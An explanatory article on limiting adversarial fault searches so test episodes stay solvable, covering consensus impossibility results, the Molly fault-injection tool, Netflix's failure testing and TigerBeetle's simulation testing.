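# How to bound an adversarial fault search so that episodes stay solvable

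## Failure models and what makes an episode unwinnable

Fault injection means deliberately breaking parts of a computer system to see whether the rest keeps working. Engineers use it on distributed systems, which are groups of machines that cooperate by sending each other messages. Researchers have also begun to use it on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. In the simplest form, a person chooses what to break, but in a fault search, a program called the adversary looks for combinations of faults that make the system or agent fail.

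Without limits, an adversary can always succeed by breaking everything. Switching off all of a database's machines, for example, teaches us nothing about the database. Where to set the limits depends on which faults a good enough system could survive, a question distributed computing theorists have studied since the 1970s.

A fault is a single thing that goes wrong, such as a crashed machine, a lost message or a tool that returns an error. A fault schedule is the full list of faults in one run, with where and when each occurs and how long it lasts. A failure model is the set of fault schedules that a system has to survive, and therefore the set that a tester may fairly use. The fault budget is the part of the failure model that limits how many faults may occur, or until when, such as "at most two crashes, and no lost messages after the first minute".

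Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), rank machine faults by how destructive they are. The mildest is crash-stop, where a machine works correctly until it stops for good. Next are omission faults, where a machine fails to send or receive some of its messages. The worst are Byzantine faults, where a machine may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to different machines. The network can also lose messages between working machines. A failure model includes timing too, because a known limit on reply time helps a machine detect that another has crashed. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto reduce a failure model to one choice each for network, machines and timing, and warn that nothing is guaranteed if the fault assumptions are wrong.

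An episode is one attempt by an agent at one task in one environment. It is unwinnable if no permitted behaviour could succeed under its fault schedule. Success usually requires both safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, for example that two machines never record different outcomes for the same payment. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, such as the payment going through. A specification needs both because a system that does nothing would satisfy safety alone.

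A system can be fault tolerant only with respect to particular faults. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, define the property relative to "the given class of faults", and the three results below show how much depends on that class.

### Three results on what a system can survive

All three concern consensus, in which each machine in a group starts with a value, say 0 or 1, and the group has to settle on one. No two machines may decide differently (agreement). If all of them start with the same value, they must decide on that value (validity). Every working machine must eventually decide (termination). The first two conditions are safety properties and the third is a liveness property.

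The oldest result concerns the Two Generals problem. Two armies camp on either side of an enemy, and their generals must agree whether to attack, communicating only by messengers who cross the enemy's valley. If the enemy may capture any messenger, no deterministic protocol guarantees agreement, validity and termination. This is almost trivial, because the enemy may capture every messenger, and generals who never hear from each other cannot coordinate. Godard and Perdereau (2021), in *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem*, note that one usually has to restrict the losses to keep the problem relevant. They compare seven restrictions, with each general sending one messenger a day.

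| Messengers the enemy may capture | Can one protocol always succeed? | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1 |
| Any of White's, none of Black's | Yes | 1 |
| Any of Black's, none of White's | Yes | 1 |
| One general's only, the generals do not know whose; after the first capture, all later ones too | Yes | 2 |
| One general's only, the generals do not know whose; any number | Yes | 2 |
| At most one a day, from either side | No | – |
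| Any | No | – |

The number of messengers lost does not determine which rows are solvable. If the enemy captures every messenger White sends but none of Black's, the problem is still solvable, because both generals can follow Black's plan. But no protocol works against an enemy who captures at most one messenger a day and can switch between White's and Black's.

The proof is short if the generals have a single day. Say White favours waiting and Black favours attacking.

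1. Suppose the enemy captures Black's messenger. White hears nothing, and for all White knows Black also favours waiting, in which case validity requires both to wait. So White waits, and by agreement Black must wait too.
2. Suppose both messengers get through. Black has received exactly what Black received in step 1, so Black waits, and White must as well.
3. Suppose the enemy captures White's messenger. White has received exactly what White received in step 2, so White waits. But Black has heard nothing, and for all Black knows White also favours attacking, so Black must attack.

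The generals now disagree, so no such protocol exists. Over *r* days there are 3^*r* possible schedules, and Godard and Perdereau number them so that each neighbouring pair looks the same to one of the generals. The same reasoning along this longer chain again leads to a contradiction. A further argument covers protocols with no fixed deadline.

Consensus can fail even when no messages are lost. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic consensus protocol can guarantee a decision if one machine may crash, even when the network delivers every message exactly once. The proof assumes that messages can take arbitrarily long, machines can run arbitrarily slowly, there are no synchronised clocks, and nothing reports a crash. The result holds even for a weaker version of the problem in which only one machine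 has to decide.

The proof calls a state of the system bivalent if both outcomes are still reachable from it. Every protocol that meets the requirements would have a bivalent starting state. From any bivalent state, some ordering of steps gives the next machine in the queue its turn, delivers its oldest waiting message, and ends in another bivalent state. Repeating this forever produces a run in which nobody decides, even though no machine crashes and every message arrives. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow such a run, because the protocol must be ready to carry on without any one machine and cannot tell a dead machine from a slow one. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, recalls that some leading researchers could not quite believe the result and went over the proof several times.

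The 1985 paper also shows that consensus is possible with no timing guarantees if all the crashes happen before the protocol starts and a strict majority of the machines is still running. The machines don't need to be told in advance which others have crashed. So a single crash at an unpredictable moment can be worse than losing nearly half the group at the outset. A fault budget that counts crashes but ignores their timing doesn't account for this difference.

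The third result restores liveness by adding a modest assumption about timing. Dwork and colleagues assume that message delays may be arbitrary for a while, but that a bound on them holds from some unknown moment onward. Consensus that survives *f* crashes is then possible exactly when the group has at least 2*f* + 1 machines, so surviving one crash takes three machines and surviving two takes five. The usual method is a majority quorum, in which each decision needs the consent of at least *f* + 1 machines. That many are still running after *f* crashes. Any two groups of *f* + 1 out of 2*f* + 1 machines share at least one member, because two groups with no member in common would need 2*f* + 2 machines. A later decision therefore always involves a machine that took part in the earlier one.

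The scheme fails with only 2*f* machines. If they are divided into two halves of *f*, each half must be able to decide alone, since the other may have crashed. But if both halves are alive and the messages between them are merely slow, both will decide alone, and they will decide differently if they started with different values.

The number of machines needed for consensus also depends on the rest of the failure model. Dwork and colleagues report that consensus can survive any number of crashes if the delay bound is known and holds from the start. Tolerating *f* Byzantine faults without unforgeable signatures raises the requirement to 3*f* + 1 machines.

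### Two meanings of "solvable"

No single protocol works against every schedule of captures available to the enemy who captures at most one messenger a day. But any one schedule is winnable if the generals know it in advance. At least one messenger gets through on the first day, and since the generals know which one, both can adopt that sender's plan.

"Solvable" can refer to two different claims here. Let Σ be the set of permitted fault schedules, and let a policy be the rule an agent or system uses to choose its actions.

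- For every schedule σ in Σ, some policy succeeds under σ. In symbols, ∀σ ∃π.
- One policy succeeds under every σ in Σ, without knowing which of them it faces. In symbols, ∃π ∀σ.

If a single policy succeeds under every schedule, then each schedule has a policy that succeeds under it. The converse is false, as in the generals example. For a smaller example, suppose an agent can complete a task with either of two tools, the adversary disables one of them, and the agent has time for only one call. An agent that knows which tool works can easily succeed under either schedule. Without that knowledge, no fixed rule succeeds under both, and choosing at random succeeds half the time.

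In distributed computing theory, "solvable" normally has the stronger meaning. Godard and Perdereau count a failure model as solvable only if one algorithm copes with every schedule in it, and the protocol that Fischer and colleagues give for machines dead from the start meets that standard. An episode is winnable in the weaker sense if some policy succeeds under its schedule, even a policy built with full knowledge of the faults, and unwinnable if none does. An adversary can therefore avoid every unwinnable episode and still produce a collection that no single agent could master. A tester who knows the schedule and finds a sequence of actions that succeeds has shown only that this one episode is winnable.

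More information about faults can make a problem solvable even when the faults stay the same. *Consensus using Asynchronous Failure Detectors* (Lynch and Sastry, 2015) studies components that supply possibly unreliable information about which machines have crashed. A sufficiently strong detector makes consensus solvable in the setting of the 1985 theorem. Similarly, the agent with two tools can win under both schedules by trying one tool and then the other, if it gets a clear error message and has time for a second call.

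The standard a tester needs depends on whether the episodes are used for evaluation or training. It is fair to blame a system for a failure only if a single policy could have handled that schedule and all the others the system had to be ready for. For training, the weaker standard at least ensures that success is possible, but in the one-call example the agent wins or loses by luck, so more practice will not improve its results.

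### Limits that are too loose or too tight

Suppose the adversary earns 1 whenever the agent fails and 0 otherwise. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* under some schedule, the adversary's expected reward is 1 − *p*. An unwinnable schedule has *p* = 0 against every agent, so it always earns the maximum. A hard but winnable schedule that the agent survives 30% of the time earns 0.7, and once the agent has improved to 90% it earns 0.1. Training the agent therefore strengthens the adversary's incentive to choose unwinnable schedules, because winnable ones earn less as the agent improves. Extra faults also rarely help an agent, so the adversary risks little by adding more. Some designs respond by changing the reward, for instance to regret, the best achievable score minus the score the agent obtained. Others cap the faults directly, as the search tool Molly does through user-set parameters.

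In testing, loose limits on the adversary lead to false bug reports. If an adversary permanently crashes three machines in a five-machine cluster that needs a majority, the cluster stops accepting writes. A report that the database hangs is accurate, but the database is supposed to hang in that situation, and an engineer has to spend time finding that out. Similarly, *Distributed Testing, Simulation, and Deterministic Replay*, a set of unsigned lesson notes, says that corrupting data in a service that promises to survive only crashes and message loss is "testing a different contract" rather than testing the original one more strictly.

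The same run can still expose a safety bug. The two surviving machines should not accept writes without a majority, however many machines the adversary has crashed. Lynch describes the 1988 protocols as designed so that no failure or timing anomaly should ever break safety, while termination may wait until the system is stable. Dwork and colleagues explain why bad timing cannot excuse a safety violation. The violation happens at some finite moment, and the run could have continued with good timing from there, which would have made it a permitted run. The same reasoning seems to extend to extra crashes, since up to any given moment the surviving machines cannot distinguish a crashed machine from one whose messages are late. It therefore makes sense for a tester to use a broad failure model for checking safety and a narrower one for checking liveness.

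An unwinnable episode provides no learning signal in training. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat the actions that led to better scores, so when every attempt at an episode scores zero, there is nothing to reinforce. The attempts still use as much computing time as useful ones would.

Engineers tend to notice limits that are too loose because failures pile up and somebody investigates, but limits that are too tight produce passing tests, which people rarely investigate. In *The Need for Realistic Failure Models in Protocol Design* (2001), Keidar and Marzullo criticised the most common fault budget in the field, "at most *t* out of *n* components fail", for ignoring how long the protocol runs and for assuming that every kind of failure is equally likely, that every component has the same chance of failing, and that components fail independently.

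Independence is probably the most dangerous of these assumptions. If five machines are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, three or more are down together about 0.001% of the time, so a budget of two crashes seems generous. If all five share a power supply that is out 0.1% of the time, losing three or more at once becomes about a hundred times more likely. As examples of correlated failures, Keidar and Marzullo cite the Code Red worm, which could infect all Microsoft web servers, and a crash that took down the entire Grapevine mail system in 1983. In their own measurements of internet traffic, some machines could reach a common partner but not each other for almost half an hour, a fault that a budget counting only crashed machines can't represent.

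They also describe consensus protocols that, after detecting *t* failures, proceed on the assumption that no more will come. A test suite capped at *t* failures would never catch this mistake because it is built on the same assumption. The remedy is to give each kind of fault its own budget, as hybrid failure models do, and to collect data on how real environments fail. Keidar and Marzullo described this data collection as still at an early stage when they wrote.

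A narrow failure model can also be a deliberate choice. Alvaro and Tymon propose injecting only delay, and only at the boundaries between services. They argue that a caller sees every fault as an explicit error, a corrupted response or a delay, and that ordinary unit tests can deal with the first two. They conjecture that delay alone would address most fault-tolerance bugs. That may well hold for services with conventional error-handling code, but it seems less safe for an AI agent, which can receive a plausible but wrong result with no error message and build the rest of its work on it. A search that injects only delay would never test for such silent faults.

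## Molly and Netflix: fault search by working back from success

Molly is a research tool that looks for faults that can break a distributed program. Three integers limit its search. Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein presented it in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015), and Alvaro's doctoral dissertation, *Data-centric Programming for Distributed Systems* (2015), gives a longer account that includes the proofs.

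A random fault injector picks some faults and checks whether anything breaks. Molly starts from a successful run and uses its lineage, the record of which data and messages led to the result, to work out every way the success came about. It then searches for faults that would have blocked all of them. The method rests on the idea that fault tolerance is redundancy, so a system that survives faults must have more than one way to reach a good outcome. Skipping faults that could not have affected the outcome rules out most fault schedules before the search begins.

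### From a successful run to a set of faults

The search alternates between running the program and reasoning about the run.

1. Molly runs the program without faults and gets a good outcome.
2. It traces the outcome back through the messages and computing steps that produced it. This gives a set of derivations, each of which is a chain of steps that was enough to produce the outcome.
3. It turns each derivation into a clause listing the faults that would break it. Any one of them is enough, so "or" joins the faults within a clause. Blocking the outcome means breaking every derivation, so "and" joins the clauses.
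4. It adds the limits on faults as further clauses and passes the whole formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a Boolean formula true.
5. Each solution is a set of faults that would defeat every derivation found so far. Molly runs the program again with those faults.
6. If the outcome fails to appear, Molly has found a bug. If the program succeeds anyway, for instance by retrying, the run has revealed a new derivation, and Molly adds it and solves again.

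Suppose machine C needs a record, and in the fault-free run it got the record twice, from B at step 1 and from A at step 2. Write L(A,C,2) for the loss of A's message to C at step 2, and X(A,1) for a crash of A at step 1. The formula is then

(L(A,C,2) ∨ X(A,1) ∨ X(A,2)) ∧ (L(B,C,1) ∨ X(B,1)).

Its solutions depend on what the adversary may do.

| Steps at which messages may get lost | Crashes allowed | Smallest sets of faults that solve the formula |
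|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None |
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 1 | Crash A and lose B's message |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | Lose both messages |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | Lose both messages, or lose one and crash the sender of the other |

If the formula has no solution, every permitted combination of faults leaves at least one derivation intact, so the program is fault tolerant for that outcome. A solution is only a candidate set of faults to test, because the program may have a fallback that the earlier run did not trigger.

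Since the limits are part of the formula, the solver never returns a schedule that breaks them. This removes the need to penalise the adversary for exceeding the limits or to discard invalid schedules afterwards.

### EOT, EFF and the crash limit

EOT ("end of time") is the length of the run in steps. In each step, machines can send messages and update their state. EFF ("end of finite failures") is the last step at which the adversary may drop a message. The third number is the maximum number of crashes. The setting ⟨6, 4, 1⟩ means runs of up to six steps, with message drops only in steps 1 to 4 and at most one crash. Setting EFF to 0 gives the crash-stop model, in which the network never drops messages.

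Molly has to stop losing messages before the run ends at EOT. Otherwise it could make every program that depends on communication fail by losing every message the program needed. It therefore keeps EFF below EOT, which leaves at least one step at the end in which messages between working machines get through. Alvaro also defends this as realistic, since networks more often fail for a while and recover than fail for ever. The program under test gets no signal when the losses end, so it has to keep trying. Dwork and colleagues designed their consensus protocols for a similar situation, in which message delays stabilise at some unknown moment.

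Crashes need their own limit because they are permanent. EFF does not apply to them, and a machine may crash after the last message loss.

Alvaro's smallest test has three machines, A, B and C, with EOT 4, EFF 2 and no crashes. Each machine can send to the other two, which makes six directed links, and the adversary can interrupt each link at step 1, step 2 or both. That gives 12 possible losses and 2^12 = 4,096 patterns of loss. The program under test sends only two messages, from A to B and from A to C, both at step 1, so the other ten losses change nothing. Molly found the bug in two runs, one without faults and one with A's message to B missing. Raising EFF to 3 would add six possible losses and bring the number of patterns to 262,144.

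By default, Molly sets EOT and EFF automatically. It starts with EFF at 0 and lengthens the run until the program does something nontrivial, because a program that has sent no messages usually satisfies its specification trivially. It then raises EFF. If a violation appears, Molly raises EOT to give the program more time to recover. If EFF reaches EOT − 1 without a violation, Molly raises both by one and continues until the user's time limit. It reports either the smallest settings that produce a counterexample or the largest settings it explored.

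The extra time after a violation is an important protection against unwinnable episodes. If a run ends at step 4, a program that would have recovered at step 5 looks exactly like one that would never have recovered. Lengthening the run reveals the difference. But the sweep that Alvaro describes changes only EOT and EFF, and a crashed machine stays down however long the run lasts. Somebody who knows what the system must guarantee still has to choose the crash limit.

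### The precondition as a second guard

Molly's users write a specification in the form "if the precondition holds, then the postcondition must hold". For a reliable broadcast, the precondition is that some working machine has the message, and the postcondition is that every working machine has it. A run counts as a bug only if the precondition holds and the postcondition does not. If A crashes before sending anything, no working machine has the message, so the run is vacuously correct. Molly doesn't try sets of faults that would make both the precondition and the postcondition false.

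How many runs this excuses depends on how the user words the precondition. In the example with 4,096 patterns, A keeps its own copy of the message, so the precondition always holds, and all 3,072 patterns that lose at least one of A's two messages count as bugs. If the user rewrites the precondition to ignore the original sender's copy, the 1,024 patterns that lose both messages become vacuously correct, leaving 2,048 bugs. The second wording is arguably too lenient, because losses end at step 2 and a program that sent the message again at step 3 would have succeeded under any of the excused patterns.

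The precondition can also hold in a run that no protocol could have passed. Suppose a database has three replicas, and the rule is that if a client gets an acknowledgement for a write, some working replica must still have that write. An adversary allowed three crashes can wait for the acknowledgement and then crash all three replicas. The precondition holds and the postcondition fails, but no replication protocol could have saved the write. Only a limit of fewer than three crashes rules this schedule out. A database that never acknowledged a write would pass the test, so a tester also needs a liveness check.

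### The programmer against the adversary

Alvaro explains the method as a match between a programmer and an adversary, with Molly playing the adversary. The two sides first agree on a specification, the program's inputs and a failure model. In each round the programmer submits a program, and the adversary watches it run and chooses faults for the next run. If the program violates the specification, the adversary wins the round. Otherwise the adversary may try other faults, and the programmer wins when none are left.

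In Alvaro's match, A has to broadcast a message to B and C. The adversary may drop messages until step 2 and may crash one machine.

**Round 1.** A sends the message once to each of the others. The adversary loses the copy meant for B and wins.

In round 2, A resends the message at every step. Losses alone can't prevent delivery, because A will still be sending after step 2. Crashing A immediately wouldn't help the adversary either, because that run would be vacuously correct. The adversary wins by letting C's copy through, losing B's copy and then crashing A, so that C has the message but B never receives it.

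In round 3, every machine that has the message resends it to all the others at every step. The adversary has no winning move, which Molly can prove from the fault-free run alone.

In round 4, machines stop resending once they receive an acknowledgement, because resending forever is impractical. In a fault-free run, acknowledgements arrive quickly and few messages go out, so the program looks fragile. One attack loses A's message to B at step 1, loses C's message to B at step 2 and crashes C. It fails because A has had no acknowledgement from B and so sends the message again. Each failed attack reveals another derivation of this kind, and eventually the adversary runs out of attacks that the failure model permits.

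In round 5, the programmer submits a well-known protocol from the research literature. When a machine first receives a message, it sends a copy to all the others and then delivers it. This is correct under crash-stop, since any working machine that delivers the message has already passed it on. But each machine relays only once, so if the adversary drops A's message to B at step 1 and C's relayed copies at step 2, B never receives the message.

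In Alvaro's terms, the round 2 program has redundancy in time but, because everything depends on A, none in space. The round 5 program has redundancy only in space. A program needs both kinds to survive lost messages as well as a crash.

The last round is fair, even though the protocol was never guaranteed to survive lost messages, because the round 3 program survives every schedule permitted in the match without knowing which one it will face. The failure model is therefore solvable in the stronger sense. If the real network loses messages, the round 5 program has a real bug there. Alvaro calls this a common error, in which a programmer deploys a component that is correct under one set of assumptions in a setting where those assumptions are false.

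### Seven bugs and what "certified" means

Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein tested 14 programs and found bugs in seven: the three losing programs from the match, three versions of the commit protocols that databases use to finish a transaction on several machines at once, and a model of Kafka, a widely used message queue. All the bugs were already known or easy to predict, so the experiment shows that Molly finds existing bugs quickly, but not that it finds bugs experts had missed.

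Molly's verdict on a commit protocol depends heavily on the failure model. In two-phase commit, a coordinator that crashes at the wrong moment leaves the other machines holding locks and waiting for a decision. Three-phase commit solves this if messages always arrive on time. When Molly was allowed to drop messages, it found a run in which two machines committed the transaction while the coordinator aborted it, an outcome Alvaro considers arguably worse than waiting.

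The Kafka bug needed two kinds of fault, a brief network failure and a crash. Kafka's leader confirms a write once every replica on a list of up-to-date replicas has acknowledged it. The network failure cut off two of the three replicas, so they dropped off the list. The leader, now alone on it, confirmed a write that no other machine had, and then crashed. The system should have survived one crash, and a leader that waited for a second replica to store each write before confirming it would have kept the data safe under the same faults. Kyle Kingsbury, an engineer who tests databases, had already found this bug by hand.

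Molly found the Kafka bug in 38 runs, out of about 2 × 10^25 possible combinations of faults, while an injector choosing faults at random needed 1,183 runs on average. But on three-phase commit, Molly needed 55 runs, more than the random injector's average of about 41. The random injector worked within Molly's limits and in its simplified simulation, so the limits themselves partly explain these low numbers.

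Molly found nothing wrong with the other seven programs. When Molly finds no bug, it "certifies that the code is bug-free for that configuration", according to Disorderly Labs, Alvaro's research group. The configuration is the program, its inputs, the set of machines, the specification and the three limits. Within that configuration, the certificate rests on a proof rather than on sampling. Alvaro proves that if some smallest set of permitted faults can prevent a good outcome, Molly will find a set that contains it and has the same effect.

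The certificates can cover very large spaces. For Flux, a protocol that keeps two copies of a data-processing system in step, Molly reached EOT 22 and EFF 21 in two minutes. Those limits allow about 6 × 10^76 combinations of faults, which Molly covered in 187 runs. The test was also demanding, because Flux had only one step to recover after the last possible loss. Programs whose redundancy appears only when something goes wrong take longer to certify. The round 4 broadcast, which retries only after a failure, took 673 runs, while the round 3 broadcast took 11 at even higher limits.

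Programs often act because something did not happen, such as an acknowledgement that never came, but a record of what happened doesn't directly explain an absence. Molly offers three ways of handling this. The quickest ignores the causes of absences and so may miss bugs. The most cautious treats anything that might have caused the absence as a possible target, and the completeness proof relies on this version.

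### Faults and timings outside the search

A certificate covers only lost messages, temporary network splits and permanent crashes. Alvaro leaves out Byzantine faults and crash recovery, in which a machine restarts without any data it had not saved to disk. Molly also runs programs in lockstep and delivers messages in a fixed order, so it can miss bugs that depend on reordering or unusual delays. Alvaro accepts this limitation to drastically cut the number of runs.

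That omission is serious for consensus protocols, because the 1985 impossibility result depends on unbounded delays. Molly found no violation of agreement in Paxos, a standard consensus protocol, but Alvaro warns that this doesn't show Paxos always reaches a decision. Molly also cannot certify protocols that make random choices, because its proof assumes that the same faults always produce the same run.

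In *Growing a protocol*, Ramasubramanian, Dahlgren and colleagues applied the method to software that was still changing. They worked with Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, on a new protocol for copying data from a primary machine to its replicas. They modelled one primary, two replicas and one document, and built up the protocol through a series of versions.

One bug appeared when the primary failed after sending a write to only some of the replicas. If a replica that had missed the write became the new primary, the replicas stayed inconsistent permanently. The researchers first found this bug with two simultaneous writes, then found that a single write could trigger it under a different fault schedule. Another bug came from a small optimisation in which replicas that had already seen a write's sequence number discarded its contents but still acknowledged it. After a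 failover, the new primary could reuse a number from an unfinished write, and some replicas would then acknowledge the new data but discard it. A much more complicated optimisation, which used checkpoints to avoid resending old writes, produced no counterexamples.

The study's main lesson is that a saved fault schedule may stop catching a bug when the code changes. Suppose a system has a bug that appears when its leader crashes. In one version the leader is the machine with the lowest number, and in the next it is the machine with the highest. A regression test that crashes machine 1 will catch the bug in the first version but miss it in the second. Ramasubramanian and colleagues therefore recommend a new search after every code change. Each search can use the same failure model.

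Their model assumed an all-knowing master in place of a working consensus protocol, so the search did not cover failures in choosing a new primary. They also acknowledge that the method ignores concurrency and asynchrony, and that finding a bug can depend on choosing the right inputs as well as the right faults.

### Netflix: the same search on live traffic

In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) describe how they adapted the method for Netflix, where a single customer request can involve dozens of internal services. Molly only accepts programs in Dedalus, a logic-based research language, or in a related language that translates into it. Netflix had far too many applications to rewrite and sometimes did not have the source code. It also had no test environment as large as the real system, so its engineers did all their failure testing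 on real customers' requests.

The team used call graphs instead of lineage. Call graphs record only which services took part in answering a request, so they are much less informative. A call graph from a normal request shows that the ratings service took part, but not that a fallback would have taken over if that service had failed, so every service looks essential.

The team solved this by learning the fallbacks from the experiments. If the search made a service fail and the customer still got a proper response, the new call graph showed what had replaced the failed service. Once, the search disabled a cache that held customers' lists of films, and another service rebuilt the list by calling several more services. From then on, the search disabled that cache only together with something in the replacement route. Each experiment therefore either found a bug or reduced the number of experiments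 left to run.

Molly repeats a run exactly, which is impossible with live requests because data and software versions keep changing. Alvaro and colleagues instead treated requests as interchangeable if they involved the same set of services. A classifier predicted that set from details such as the web address and device type, and the search used only requests with confident predictions.

The team also needed a new test of success, because some applications returned a "200 OK" status code along with an error that the customer could see. They used reports from customers' devices instead, and applied each set of faults to several requests. The search recorded a bug only if more than 75% of those requests failed. This threshold filters out chance failures but not unwinnable schedules, which fail every time.

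Some faults also broke the devices' error reporting. The team counted missing reports as failures, accepting some false alarms, because otherwise any fault that blocked the reports would have looked harmless.

The main trial tested "App Boot", the request that starts the Netflix application and loads the first list of videos. It had hundreds of potential failure points, and trying every combination would have taken roughly 2^100 experiments. The search covered the space in just under 200 experiments and found 11 critical failures, several of which needed a combination of faults. The count rose as the work went on. The Register (2016) reported five failures that February, and *monkeys in lab coats*, Alvaro and Andrus's slides for a conference talk, gives six.

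"Covered" is a weaker guarantee at Netflix than in Molly, because the model contained only the fallbacks that earlier experiments had revealed, and the system kept changing. The method also assumes that a fallback that worked once under certain faults will work again, which Alvaro and Tymon list as one of its shortcomings. A fallback might handle a few experimental requests but fail when every customer needs it at once.

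#### Was there a fault budget?

Alvaro and colleagues describe no equivalent of Molly's crash limit in their account of the Netflix adaptation and its results. They mention injecting faults into only a small fraction of requests, and one request at a time, to limit the "blast radius". This protects customers from the experiment, but the search can still choose a hopeless combination of faults for the requests it affects.

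Each clause of the formula lists services whose failure would break one known route to a good response. Without a cap on simultaneous faults, the formula always has a solution, because making every service fail breaks every route. Molly can stop and report a program as safe when the formula has no solution, but without a cap it never can. It can only work through the candidates, and some will be sets of failures that no one could expect Netflix to survive, such as the failure of a gateway that handles every request. An engineer then has to decide which findings are bugs.

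The formula may also have far more solutions than anyone can test. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) notes that a solution identifies only where to inject faults. The tester can still choose between different faults at each point, such as an aborted call or a delay, which further increases the number of experiments.

Alvaro and colleagues propose ranking the candidates by likelihood. The solver would look for the most likely set of faults that could prevent a good outcome, rather than asking whether any such set exists. It would draw on past failure rates, manufacturers' figures, the network layout and information about software versions. They present this as future work and report no results from it.

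If faults are independent and rare, the probability of a set of faults is roughly the product of their individual probabilities. The most likely set is then the one with the smallest sum of −log *p*, where *p* is each fault's probability. Suppose a request fails if a certain database is down, or if a cache and its backup are both down. The database is down 0.001% of the time, the cache 1% and the backup 2%. The cache and backup are down together 0.02% of the time, so that failure is 20 times as likely as the database failure. A search that budgets by number of faults would test the database first and, with a cap of one fault, would never test the pair.

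The calculation assumes that faults are independent, an assumption Keidar and Marzullo criticised in simpler fault budgets. Information about the network layout could presumably help correct for shared causes of failure. A ranking also limits the search only if it has a cut-off, such as excluding sets of faults expected less than once in ten years. Even a likely fault may be impossible to recover from. For example, customers' internet connections often fail, and no fallback inside Netflix can deliver a video when that happens.

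## TigerBeetle and Jepsen: keeping a database cluster recoverable under test

Unlike Netflix's search, TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, has a fixed rule for which combinations of failures it should survive, and its developers test against that rule. The database keeps the same data on several replicas. One replica, the primary, puts incoming requests in order, and the others copy its log. If the primary fails, the others replace it through a procedure called a view change.

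TigerBeetle's developers rely on deterministic simulation testing. Ordinary tests of a distributed system are hard to repeat because messages, disks and clocks behave differently each time. A deterministic simulator runs the real database code for a whole cluster on one computer, but replaces the clock, network and disks with simulated versions. A random seed determines every event, so the same seed and code version always reproduce the same run. Simulated time can also pass much faster than real time. According to TigerBeetle's *Deterministic Simulation Testing*, one minute in its simulator, the VOPR, equals days of real-world testing.

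### Safety mode and liveness mode

The VOPR originally injected faults at random for the whole run. At each tick of simulated time, it might crash a running replica, restart a crashed one, drop a message, or corrupt a disk read or write. It also checked throughout that the database's answers were consistent with handling requests one at a time in a valid order. The developers now call this safety mode, and TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* explains why they added a second mode.

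In safety mode, every crashed replica eventually restarts and every broken connection eventually heals, so the simulator misses bugs that a restart or a repaired connection would clear. Suppose replica A can send messages to B and C but can't receive any. A hears nothing from the primary and calls for a view change. If B and C join in, the cluster stops processing requests while it installs a new primary. A can't hear the new primary either, so it calls for another view change, and this repeats until the connection heals. B and C are healthy and connected, so they should have been able to keep working without A. The developers had to find this bug without the simulator.

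Liveness mode works as follows.

1. The simulator runs in safety mode for a while, which can leave the cluster in almost any state.
2. It picks a quorum of replicas, called the core.
3. It restarts any core replicas that are down and repairs all connections between them.
4. It makes every failure outside the core permanent.
5. It continues the run and checks that the core processes all the requests before a timeout.

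Replicas outside the core may stay crashed, cut off or half-connected forever, and they may fall behind as long as they don't hold up the core. TigerBeetle's limit depends on where a fault is, so it allows the permanent one-way break in the example above. Molly could never inject that break, because its limits end all message losses at a set step. They also cap the number of crashes. TigerBeetle's replicas aren't told which of them are in the core, so the database needs a single policy that works for any core, which is the stronger sense of "solvable".

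The new mode soon found a bug in how replicas repair their logs. Replica A was missing entries 5 and 6, B had only entry 6, and C had only entry 5. A alternated its repair requests between B and C to spread the load, but it also alternated between the two entries, so it always requested entry 5 from B and entry 6 from C. It would never have received either entry, even though both were available. In safety mode, A would eventually have restarted, which would have reset its counter and hidden the problem.

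### Disk damage that leaves a copy somewhere

A healthy quorum cannot recover data if none of its members has an intact copy. TigerBeetle's *Safety* says that a record is lost only if it is corrupted on every replica, and that the system would then halt safely. A fair test of recovery must therefore leave an intact copy of each record on at least one replica.

In August 2026, TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* described how the simulator now applies this standard to individual replicas. A majority may answer every request while the remaining replicas are stuck, so checking only that the cluster responds can miss a serious problem. The simulator can read each replica's internal state, which allows two stricter checks.

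The first concerns recovery from a replica's own disk. A replica that restarts with damage at the head of its log, where the newest entry is, cannot recover without the other replicas. A replica with an undamaged log should recover alone, with one known exception. If all the replicas crashed together and waited for each other unnecessarily, the cluster would never restart. The simulator therefore treats unnecessary waiting as a bug, even in runs where the other replicas respond.

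The second check concerns data that survives only on other replicas. In the post's example, three replicas are each missing six of nine blocks, leaving exactly one copy of each block in the cluster. Many protocols assume that a damaged replica can copy everything from an intact one, but here every replica is damaged. TigerBeetle's replicas store the same content at the same position on disk, so they can fetch single blocks from each other. If a block is still missing at the end of a run, the simulator searches every replica for an intact copy. If it finds one, the database fails the test. Otherwise, the loss is excused.

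This rule is for judging damage, and the post doesn't give the rule for deciding where to put it. But the judging rule does prevent false bug reports about unrecoverable blocks.

Suppose a cluster has six replicas, R1 to R6, and each should hold the same six blocks, making 36 copies in all.

| Damage | Copies damaged | Is it fair to demand full recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps only block 1, R2 only block 2, and so on to R6 | 30 | Yes, every block has one intact copy |
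| Block 1 is damaged on all six replicas | 6 | No, block 1 no longer exists |
| Same as the first row, but R6 has crashed for good | 30 | No, the only copy of block 6 is out of reach |

The permitted pattern destroys five times as many copies as the forbidden pattern in the second row, so a cap on the number of damaged blocks would be a poor limit. The third row combines two faults that the cluster could survive separately. In liveness mode, then, the core itself must hold an intact copy of every block, even if copies survive elsewhere in the cluster.

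### Jepsen's tests from the outside

Jepsen is a testing project run by Kyle Kingsbury, who found the Kafka bug by hand. It tests real databases by sending them requests, as an ordinary client would, while crashing processes, cutting connections and damaging files. *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025) reports on tests of clusters with three to six replicas. TigerBeetle paid for the tests.

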